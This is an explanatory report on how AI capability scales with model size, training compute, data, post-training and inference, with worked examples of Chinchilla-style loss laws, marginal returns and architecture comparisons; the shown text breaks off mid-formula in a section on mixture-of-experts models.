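# How AI capabilities scale with model size, training compute, post-training and inference, and what each adds at the margin

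## What is scaled, what is measured, and what a marginal return is

Large language models learn to predict text, and people use them to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks as agents. A model's size is the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, it contains. Researchers have found that performance rises in fairly regular ways as developers make models larger, use more computation to train them, train them further after the first stage, do more engineering around the finished model, and use more computation each time it runs. A scaling law is a formula fitted to such a regularity.

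The marginal return is the improvement from a little more of one resource. It is the useful quantity for deciding where to spend next or estimating how capable AI systems will be in two years. "A little more" can mean one more unit, such as a dollar or an hour of a chip's time, or one more doubling. The return can look large or small in the same data, depending on which is meant.

### From pretraining to use

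*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the whole development of six open models. Development begins with pretraining, in which the model reads a very large body of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and training adjusts its parameters so that it predicts each next token better. The institute's 32-billion-parameter model was pretrained on almost 22 trillion tokens, then trained on about 1.9 trillion more from carefully chosen text with longer documents, a stage the developers call mid-training. The resources used in both stages are data and training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes.

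Post-training refines the resulting model. For its largest model, the institute trained five specialist models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. It then merged the specialists into one model and finished with fine-tuning on demonstrations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers typically alternate between such training and testing until the model meets their specification.

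Developers rarely publish how much compute each of these stages uses. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) is an exception, reporting measurements of every stage for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Training the 32-billion-parameter base model took 1.12 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour). Turning the base into a reasoning model took another 97,000, and turning the base into an ordinary instruction-following model took 7,000. Generating attempts for reinforcement learning used 87% of the energy in the reasoning model's own post-training. These figures cover only the final runs. Experiments and failed runs used 82% of the project's 8.34 million GPU-hours, so a scaling curve that counts only final runs leaves out most of the project's compute.

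Elicitation draws more performance from an existing model through prompts, tools, light fine-tuning or a scaffold, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, does this. Staff try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures before starting the real test. Skilled labour accounts for much of the cost of elicitation.

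The last thing scaled is inference compute, which is used to run the model and is often counted in output tokens. A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers, and letting it write more can improve its answers. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) starts from developers' shift to scaling inference after GPT-4, when larger training runs had met difficulties. More inference compute can partly make up for a smaller model. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that the smaller of its two models gets reasoning results comparable to the larger one's when it is allowed to think for longer, but still does worse on tests of knowledge.

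### Counting training compute

A simple rule gives the training compute C of a language model from its number of parameters N and the number of tokens D in its training data:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Estimation*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, explains where the 6 comes from. To process one token, the model performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about four more operations per parameter, bringing the total to about six.

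The 32-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* has 32.2 billion parameters, leaving out those that convert tokens to and from numbers, and was trained on 21.92 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 32.2 billion × 21.92 trillion, or about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, N is the number in use. The institute's largest model has about 376 billion parameters, counted the same way, but uses 23.6 billion on each token, and it was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Its pretraining therefore took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half as much as the 32-billion-parameter model, although it has about twelve times as many parameters.

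The dollar cost of a given number of operations depends on the chip's peak speed, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the price of a GPU-hour. Epoch AI assumes a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and an achieved share of 15% to 35% in pretraining. At those speeds, 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes 3.4 to 7.9 million GPU-hours, which costs $7 million to $16 million at $2 per GPU-hour. For reinforcement learning, Epoch AI assumes a share of 5% to 20%, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts. An operation in post-training therefore tends to cost more than one in pretraining.

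### Measures of improvement

The loss is the measure closest to training. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, averaged per token. A loss of 2 (in natural logarithms) means that the model typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 13.5%, and a loss of 1.9 raises that to about 15%. Because text is partly unpredictable, some loss would remain for any model. The rest is called the reducible loss.

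A benchmark is a set of tasks, and accuracy is the share of them that a model gets right. David Rein of METR said in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP that models usually do very poorly on a benchmark at first, then improve until they reach 100% or a "noise ceiling" set by errors in the questions. After that, the benchmark can no longer measure progress.

To avoid this problem, Epoch AI combines results on many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which has no maximum. Epoch sets the scale's arbitrary zero and unit by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. A ten-point increase should in theory represent the same advance anywhere on the scale.

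The time horizon measures capability in a more familiar unit, the time a task takes human experts. METR times experts on software tasks, fits a curve to an agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and finds the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. For GPT-5, that was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The agent itself usually does the work several times faster than a human. With METR's current tasks, estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

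### Three shapes of curve

Plot any of these measures against the amount of a resource, x, and one of three shapes usually fits.

| Shape | Formula | Return to one more unit | Return to one more doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | L = E + A/xᵇ | loss falls by about b(L − E)/x | reducible loss L − E shrinks by a factor of 2ᵇ |
| Straight line against the logarithm | y = a + k·log₂x | about 1.44k/x | k |
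| S-curve | p = c/(1 + (m/x)ˢ) | about s·p(1 − p/c)/x | the ratio p/(c − p) grows by a factor of 2ˢ |

Loss usually follows a power law in the resource x, L(x) = E + Ax^(−b), where E is the loss no model can remove, A is a constant, and b sets how fast the rest shrinks. If b is 0.15, for example, each doubling of x removes about a tenth of the remaining reducible loss, however large x already is. A reducible loss of 1.00 falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73 over three doublings, and halving it takes about a hundred times the resource.

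In the straight line against the logarithm, each doubling adds the same amount k. This sounds like a constant return, and per doubling it is one. Suppose that a score rises by 5 points with every doubling of a budget that starts at $1 million:

| Budget rises | Extra spending | Points gained | Points per extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| from $1 million to $2 million | $1 million | 5 | 5 |
| from $8 million to $16 million | $8 million | 5 | 0.63 |
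| from $64 million to $128 million | $64 million | 5 | 0.08 |
| from $512 million to $1,024 million | $512 million | 5 | 0.01 |

The tenth doubling of spending adds as many points as the first but costs 512 times as much. A logarithmic horizontal axis obscures this because it gives equal width to equal ratios, so the first million dollars of extra spending takes up as much room as the last 512 million. On a linear axis, half of the total gain from the ten doublings falls within the first 3% of the width. The philosopher Toby Ord makes the same point about a chart of mathematics scores against the number of tokens a reasoning model writes. The scores lie along a straight line, but the token axis is logarithmic, so steady improvement requires exponential growth in tokens.

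There are still decent reasons to use a logarithmic axis. AI budgets span many factors of ten, and if spending doubles every year, equal distances on the axis represent equal periods of time. Whether returns diminish also depends on the unit of output. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If gaining 5 ECI points also required doubling the budget, the time horizon would grow in proportion to spending. Each extra dollar would then add the same number of minutes of task length, even though the return in ECI points would fall steeply. Which unit matters depends on the value of the work, which scaling curves don't measure.

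The S-curve suits measures with a floor and a ceiling, such as accuracy. In the formula, c is the ceiling, m is the amount of resource needed to reach half of it, and s is the steepness. With c at 100% and s = 1, each doubling of the resource doubles the odds of success, which takes a model from 1% to 2%, from 50% to 67%, or from 98% to 99%. A doubling therefore adds far fewer points near the floor or the ceiling than in the middle. If s is 1 or below, each additional dollar raises the score by less than the one before, even though the lower half of the curve bends upwards on a logarithmic axis and can look like accelerating returns. Returns per dollar rise for a while only if s is above 1, so that a doubling more than doubles the odds.

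Epoch AI builds the ECI from S-curves of this kind, one per benchmark, with the model's capability on the horizontal axis in place of a resource. In its data, the versions of Llama 2, a 2023 model family, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters scored 17%, 34% and 70% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K in March 2023, and 1% on a much harder set of practice problems for a mathematics competition. Either benchmark would have shown little difference between GPT-4 and a better model. The essay *a benchmark is a sensor* concludes from Epoch AI's formula that a benchmark is most sensitive at one level of capability, and that the steeper its curve, the narrower the range of capability it can usefully measure.

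Over a few doublings, the three shapes can be hard to tell apart. The middle of an S-curve is nearly straight when plotted against the logarithm of the scaled quantity, and so is a stretch of a power law with a small exponent. In the example above, the first three doublings cut the loss by 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08, and ordinary noise could hide the differences between those cuts. The formulas give clearly different predictions only far beyond the data.

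### Compute-equivalent gain

Improvements other than more training compute need a common currency. Ten points on a mathematics test and ten on a knowledge test are not the same achievement, and neither compares directly with a lower loss. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed to express each improvement as the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. Their procedure has four steps:

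1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same C, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach that higher performance.
4. Divide C′ by C. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

In their toy case, a model with an enhancement performs as well as a plain model trained with five times the compute, so the gain is 5. If the score rises by 5 points with each doubling of training compute, an enhancement with a gain of 5 adds about 11.6 points, because multiplying compute by five is about 2.32 doublings.

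Because of this division, the measure depends on how much the score rises with each doubling of training compute. Where it rises by only 1 point per doubling, the same 11.6 points correspond to a gain of about 3,100. A large gain may therefore mean that the enhancement is powerful, or that training compute does little for the task. Davidson and colleagues also warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark is not necessarily worth five times the training compute overall, because enhancements are often narrow and extra training tends to help across tasks. Their ratio also leaves out the compute that the enhancement itself uses, in fine-tuning beforehand and in inference at each use, so they list those amounts separately.

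### Slope, ceiling and shift

Arguments about whether scaling "still works" often conflate the slope of a curve, its ceiling and the movement of the whole curve over time. The slope is what the next doubling of a resource adds. The ceiling is the level that unlimited amounts of the resource would reach, and a steep slope today is only weak evidence that the ceiling is high. For example, two training methods might follow S-curves with s = 1. The first has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway there with 1 unit of compute, while the second has a ceiling of 90% and needs 4 units to get halfway. At 4 units, the first method reaches 48% and the second 45%. At 16 units, the first reaches 56% and the second 72%. A developer who compared them only up to 4 units would pick the worse method for a large run.

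Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on chess games and then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Earlier work had described returns to reinforcement learning with an S-curve. Most of the chess runs covered only the early part of that curve, from which no one can reliably identify a ceiling, so the researchers fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The slope gives the gain in points per tenfold increase in compute, but the line does not show where improvement ends.

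The curve shifts when better data or methods give a higher score for the same compute. If they cut the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, the curve moves left and keeps its shape. If the factor grows with scale, the slope changes too. Trends over time combine these shifts with growth in compute. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest ECI score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning, but neither rate measures the return to compute. For example, if a score gains 5 points per doubling of compute, compute quadruples each year, and better methods halve the compute needed for any given score each year, the score rises by 15 points a year, 10 from added compute and 5 from methods. Attributing all 15 points to the two doublings of compute would give a slope of 7.5 points per doubling instead of 5.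 If compute then stopped growing, the score would rise by only 5 points a year, even though the slope had not changed.

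## How loss falls with model size, data and training compute

Training compute is about six times the product of a model's parameters and its training tokens, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on less text. The loss depends partly on the balance between the two. OpenAI and DeepMind each measured this trade-off in the early 2020s and reached very different conclusions about how large a model should be.

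### Two answers to how large a model should be

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power of each resource when the others were not a bottleneck, with exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for tokens and 0.050 for optimally allocated compute. Doubling the parameters therefore cut the loss by only about 5%. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73, so with ten times the compute, the best model was about 5.4 times larger and trained on only 1.9 times as much text. Developers accordingly built very large models and trained them on relatively little text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

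Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best model size for a given amount of compute in three ways. First, they trained each size for several durations and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and found the size with the lowest loss for each. Third, they fitted one formula to all the final losses. The best size grew as compute to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 in the three estimates, which means that model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

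To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with roughly as much compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and over four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter). Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the earlier study had gone wrong over the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is and which developers usually lower as training proceeds. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for every run, however short. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this by reproducing the earlier result and correcting one thing at a time:

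| Set-up | Exponent of best size against compute |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' original | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute of the output layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also lowering the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.57 |
| Constant learning rate, with optimiser settings tuned for each model size | 0.50 |

The suspected cause made little difference. Warm-up, the opening stretch in which the learning rate rises from zero, mattered much more. It was so long that small models needed extra text to get through it, which made the need for data appear to grow slowly with scale. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of the error to parameter counting. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the parameters that convert tokens to numbers, which make up a large share of a small model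 but a negligible share of a large one. When Pearce and Song applied that count to Chinchilla's loss formula over the range of model sizes in Kaplan's study, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. Both explanations trace the error to small models, where details that hardly matter at larger scales can change the slope of the fitted curve.

DeepMind's third method also had a fault. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered 245 data points from the colours of a published chart and refitted the formula to 240 of them (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024). The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's scale, but DeepMind had used 20. The fitting program had averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, so it stopped before reaching the best fit. Rounding in the published constants added a further bias. The refit gives about 20 tokens per parameter,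 in line with the other two methods.

That ratio has proved fairly robust. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the original paper's parameter counts could be interpreted in three ways, differing by up to 15%, but that all three gave a ratio near 20.

### The law and the best split of a budget

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

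L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

As before, E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for having trained on only D tokens. A and B set how large the two penalties are, and α and β set how quickly they shrink. With the replication's constants, the law is

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

The best split of a budget C follows in four steps.

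1. Since C ≈ 6ND, the budget allows D = C/(6N) tokens. Substituting this leaves N as the only unknown: L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β.
2. A larger N shrinks the size penalty and enlarges the data penalty. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel, so set the derivative with respect to N to zero: −αA/N^(α+1) + βB(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0.
3. Multiply by N and rearrange: αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At the best split, 1% more parameters would remove exactly as much loss as 1% more tokens.
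4. Solve for N, which gives N = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)). The rest of the budget goes to data, D = C/(6N).

With the replication's constants, the best model size grows as C^0.51 and the best amount of data as C^0.49. When both grow at these rates, the reducible loss falls as C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β) = 0.178. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.178), or 0.66, removing about a third of it. Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute.

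The same formula can estimate how much compute a bad split between parameters and data wastes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes the method, which is to calculate the loss that a lopsided model reaches and then the compute that the best split would need to reach the same loss. For Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the best split would have needed about half the compute DeepMind used.

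### What the next tenfold buys

At 6 × 10²³ FLOP, close to Chinchilla's budget, the best split is 74 billion parameters and 1.36 trillion tokens, with a loss of 1.973, of which 0.156 is reducible. The next table applies the law to larger budgets. Its last two columns show what happens if all the extra compute goes into model size, or all of it into data.

| Compute (FLOP) | Best size and data | Reducible loss, best split | If only size grows | If only data grows |
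|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²³ | 74 billion, 1.36 trillion | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| 6 × 10²⁴ | 240 billion, 4.2 trillion | 0.104 | 0.112 | 0.113 |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 780 billion, 12.8 trillion | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.094 |
| 6 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 trillion, 39 trillion | 0.046 | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| No limit | no limit | 0 | 0.076 | 0.080 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.053, the second by 0.035 and the third by 0.023. Each FLOP added in the second increase lowers the loss about a fifteenth as much as one added in the first. The first increase raises the typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token from 13.9% to 14.7%, and a perfect model would reach only 16.2%. Whether such small changes matter depends on what the model can do at each level of loss, which the law does not predict.

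Putting a tenfold increase in training compute entirely into model size, or entirely into data, still yields over four-fifths of the gain from the best split. A second tenfold increase used the same way yields little more than half the gain from the best split, because the resource held fixed now accounts for most of the reducible loss. About half of the original reducible loss would remain however much the other resource grew.

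Small models show the same flattening. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) trained a 271-million-parameter model on 12.5 to 200 tokens of fresh text per parameter, not counting the parameters that convert between tokens and numbers. Four successive doublings of the data cut the loss by 0.080, 0.061, 0.051 and 0.040.

### Small models trained for a long time

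Few developers now follow the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. It minimises the loss for a given training budget, but larger models cost more to run, so a developer that expects heavy use may accept a higher loss for that budget in return for a smaller model. Meta's Llama 2 7B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or about 290 per parameter, according to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026). *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) gives 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 8B (about 1,900 per parameter) and 6 trillion for the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 7B (about 860). The 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model was trained on about 680 tokens per parameter.

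These cases are ordinary. Huang and colleagues collected figures for 257 base models. Among dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, the median number of training tokens per parameter was about 6,800 for models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those with 1 to 10 billion, and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. Researchers call training on so much text for a model's size overtraining, although the extra text still improves the model.

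The law gives a rough price. Each row below reaches the same loss of 1.973:

| Parameters | Tokens needed | Training compute, relative to the best split |
|---|---|---|
| 74 billion | 1.36 trillion | 1 |
| 37 billion | 3.4 trillion | 1.3 |
| 25 billion | 8.5 trillion | 2.1 |
| 15 billion | 95 trillion | 14 |
| 11 billion or fewer | no amount is enough | – |

Halving the model from the best size halves the compute needed to run it and requires only about a quarter more training compute. A model a fifth of the best size requires far more training compute than one of the best size. Even with unlimited fresh text, the size penalty remains, so a model of N parameters cannot get below a loss of E + A/N^α. Any target loss therefore has a smallest model that can reach it. Here that model has 11 billion parameters, about 15% of the best size with these constants. How far below the best size to go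 depends on how much use the developer expects.

Experiments by Huang and colleagues also found that a smaller model's loss stayed slightly higher than a larger model's, even with much more training compute. Their 778-million-parameter model, trained on 12.5 tokens per parameter, reached a loss of 2.205. Their 271-million-parameter model, which takes about a third as much compute to run, reached 2.237 at 200 tokens per parameter, with about one and a half times the larger model's training compute. At 350 tokens per parameter, with over two and a half times the larger model's training compute, it reached 2.211.

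For heavily overtrained models the price list should be read loosely, because the formula is least accurate where size and data are far out of balance. It adds the two penalties, so extra text removes the same amount of loss from a small model as from a large one. At Meta, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this against a published grid of 404 runs and found that growing size and data together lowers the loss by more than the two separate gains combined. They raise the sum of the penalties to a fitted power k:

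L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla law. The change cut the average error on models larger than those used in the fit from 1.5% to 0.5% on the published grid, and from 0.8% to 0.4% on Meta's own grid. Huang and colleagues' fit corresponds to a k of about 0.27. At that value the larger penalty dominates, so the scarcer resource nearly determines the loss.

The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the choice of formula. Videau and colleagues estimate that, at the largest budgets in use, the best ratios under the additive and coupled laws differ by a factor of 100, and their measurements favour the coupled law. The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is therefore a good guide for budgets up to about Chinchilla's, but doubtful for much larger ones.

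### When text runs short

The law assumes that every token is new. For the last budget in the table of tenfold increases, the best split between model size and data requires 39 trillion tokens, and an overtrained model would need far more. The supply of good text does not grow as fast as compute, so developers train for several passes, or epochs, over the best sources.

The first scaling law for repeated text came in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which reported that repetition helps, with diminishing returns. The law replaces D by an effective number of tokens. If a developer has U unique tokens and makes R passes over them,

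D_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))]

R* sets how fast repeated text loses its value. Huang and colleagues' fit gives an R* of 14.6 when there are 100 unique tokens per parameter. At that value, four passes over a dataset are worth one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text. For sixteen passes the multiple is about 10, and it never exceeds 15.6. Huang and colleagues measured only up to four passes, so the values beyond that are extrapolations.

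Within that range, repetition did remarkably well. For the 271-million-parameter model, Huang and colleagues' losses allow a direct comparison between four passes over a text and one pass over four times as much:

| Unique tokens per parameter | One pass | Four passes | One pass over four times the text | Share of the fresh text's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 2.469 | 2.343 | 2.328 | 90% |
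| 25 | 2.389 | 2.284 | 2.277 | 94% |
| 50 | 2.328 | 2.240 | 2.237 | 97% |

Repeating text helped more when the model had more unique text for its size. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) treats repetition as useful training plus increasing harm from overfitting, in which the model learns the peculiarities of its training text. It similarly finds that this harm rises faster for larger models and smaller collections of text.

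Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found the reverse. In their runs, with models of 14 to 600 million parameters, repeated tokens lost value as the amount of unique text per parameter rose. Extrapolating, they conclude that the common rule of four epochs holds only for models of about 3 billion parameters trained near the 20-to-1 ratio, and that larger models, or models with more text per parameter, should repeat less. The disagreement may come from differences in method, though nobody has shown this. Huang and colleagues retuned the training settings for every model size and amount of text and used a coupled law, while Qin and colleagues searched more narrowly and added the penalties. Today's models are trained on hundreds of tokens per parameter, and at that ratio the two fits imply opposite choices about repeating text.

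Developers can also have another model paraphrase the text. Qin and colleagues found that this worked better than repeating the text when very small models had little of it to train on. Their fitted law predicts almost no benefit from paraphrasing for models with 7 billion parameters or more.

### Why a power law

None of this explains why the penalties shrink as powers of N and D. Besiroglu and colleagues mention two theories, by Michaud and colleagues and by Bordelon and colleagues.

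Michaud's theory treats what a model learns as a list of separate facts and skills, learned in order of how often they are useful. If the k-th item is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+s), a model that has learned the first n items still fails on the rest, whose combined frequency is proportional to 1/n^s. If each item also takes up a fixed number of parameters, the loss falls as a power of N with exponent s. Rarer items take more text to learn because they appear less often, which gives a power law in D with the smaller exponent s/(1 + s). In this simple form, the theory correctly predicts power laws but gets the relationship between their exponents wrong. An exponent of 0.35 for parameters implies 0.26 for data, but the replication found 0.37.

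Bordelon's theory uses a simplified, solvable model of training instead of a list of skills. In this model, the strengths of patterns in the data fall off as a power law, and the strongest patterns are learned first. Both theories therefore derive the power law in the loss from one they assume in the data, which leaves open why text has that structure.

A geometric explanation that doesn't need the assumption treats the model as dividing a space of possible inputs into N regions and giving one answer in each. In a space of d dimensions, the width of a region shrinks as 1/N^(1/d), and the error shrinks with it. A small exponent would then mean that text varies in many independent ways.

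### How far beyond the fitted range

Chinchilla was a long extrapolation, trained with about 190 times the compute of the largest budget in the valley experiments. It confirmed that the smaller model would perform better, but Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two comparable runs at that scale.

Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for one model in an open suite, reports a stricter test. The project registered its forecast before training the largest model, which had 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens with 10²³ FLOP. The forecast, based on runs that used 300 times less compute, came within 0.2% of the final loss. This is the best public evidence that a well-made scaling law can predict loss across two orders of magnitude of compute. The test still falls short of the scale of current practice, since the 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon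 model took about 40 times as much compute as Marin's largest. Published loss records from OpenAI and Anthropic extend to more compute, but they also reflect changes in data and methods, so they do not test a law for one fixed recipe.

Percentage errors in the loss look smaller than they are, because most of the loss is irreducible. At 10²³ FLOP, the predicted loss under the replication's law is 2.03, of which 0.21 is reducible. An error of 0.2% is about 2% of the reducible part, which is excellent. An error of 2.5% would be 0.05, as much as the loss falls with the next tenfold increase in compute in the table above.

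Errors of that size are common. Videau and colleagues fitted the additive and coupled laws to their two grids, then forecast the loss of runs beyond the grids in both model size and data. The additive law's forecasts were off by an average of 2.5% on one grid and 5.2% on the other, and the coupled law's by 2.3% and 0.7%. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports a similar test, which used Chinchilla models of up to 4 billion parameters to forecast the loss of larger ones. A power law's forecasts were off by 1.3% on average, and those of a surface with extra curvature by 0.8%.

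Such errors grow as the fit is extrapolated further. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that a small error in the exponent compounds with each further tenfold increase in scale. An error in the irreducible loss also distorts the fitted exponent, and the irreducible loss is the hardest constant to measure because no training run comes near it. The original Chinchilla fit put it at 1.69 and the replication at 1.82, a gap nearly as large as all the reducible loss left at Chinchilla's budget. Increasing compute another tenfold would lower the loss by 0.067 with the original constants, but by 0.053 with the replication's.

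Huang and colleagues could not determine the irreducible loss. Their fit pushed it to the lowest value they allowed, 0.5, and when they removed that limit it fell further, with no change in how well the formula matched the data. Their law still predicted the losses of a model 3.3 times larger than any in the fit to within 0.3%, so a law can accurately predict the loss of a somewhat larger model while giving almost no information about the irreducible loss.

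## How the curve differs between architectures

The loss law in N and D describes one architecture, the dense transformer, which uses a mechanism called attention to draw directly on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Other architectures follow curves of the same general form with different constants.

### Constant factors and exponents

When training compute C is split optimally between model size and data, the reducible loss falls roughly as K/C^γ, where K sets the height of the curve and γ sets how steeply it falls. An architecture that only lowers K saves the same proportion of compute at every budget. One with a larger γ saves a larger proportion as the budget grows, but it may do worse than the standard design at small budgets.

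Suppose a standard architecture has a reducible loss of 0.400 at 10²⁰ FLOP and a γ of 0.15. A "frugal" architecture has the same γ but reaches any given loss with half the compute. A "steep" architecture has a higher reducible loss at 10²⁰ FLOP, 0.440, but a γ of 0.18.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Standard | Frugal | Steep | Compute-equivalent gain, steep over standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.400 | 0.361 | 0.440 | 0.5 |
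| 10²² | 0.200 | 0.181 | 0.192 | 1.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 3.3 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.037 | 8.4 |

The steep curve (K₂, γ₂) crosses the standard one (K₁, γ₁) at C× = (K₂/K₁)^(1/(γ₂ − γ₁)). With compute in units of 10²⁰ FLOP, this is 1.1^(1/0.03) = 24, or 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The steep curve passes the frugal one at about 7.7 × 10²² FLOP. The steep architecture's gain over the standard one is (C/C×)^(γ₂/γ₁ − 1), which here grows by a factor of 1.6 for each tenfold increase in compute. A developer who tested all three architectures at 10²⁰ FLOP would rank the steep one last, although it is the best of them at 10²⁴ FLOP.

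### From LSTMs to transformers

The move from long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) to transformers is the clearest measured case of a change in slope. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps what it has read in a fixed-size memory.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tries to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. The researchers first removed key innovations of the period from small models. These innovations accounted for a factor of less than 10, and published estimates for others added less than another factor of 10. That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so they looked for changes whose benefit grows with scale.

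One experiment compared three families of models with roughly 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, with the learning rate tuned for each family. The families were a modern transformer, the same transformer with older versions of four components (such as the activation function and the position encoding), and an LSTM. The fitted exponents of reducible loss against compute were 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the older version and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two transformers' curves are therefore almost parallel, and the four newer components amount to little more than a constant factor, but the LSTM's curve is clearly flatter.

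The fitted curves for the LSTM and the modern transformer cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, below the range of the experiments. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the tested innovations together gave a 7.9-fold efficiency gain over the LSTM. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a large budget in 2023, the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers is 352-fold. The later switch from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's split between model size and data multiplies this by 3.7, and changes that help equally at every scale multiply it by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total.

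The total is very uncertain because it comes from extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total would be 485 or 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the logarithmic gain in every variation. Researchers have spent years learning to tune large transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap.

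### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The total number of parameters, N, determines how much the model can store, and the number used for each token, called the active parameters Nₐ, determines the compute per token. The sparsity S is the share of experts not used for a given token, which is roughly the share of parameters not used. The largest K2-Horizon model is about 94% sparse.

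Early measurements suggested that experts would stop helping in very large models. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, fitted a law to 168 models with up to 512 experts. Leaving out a correction for very small and very large numbers of experts n, it is

log L = a log Nₐ + b log n + c (log Nₐ)(log n) + d

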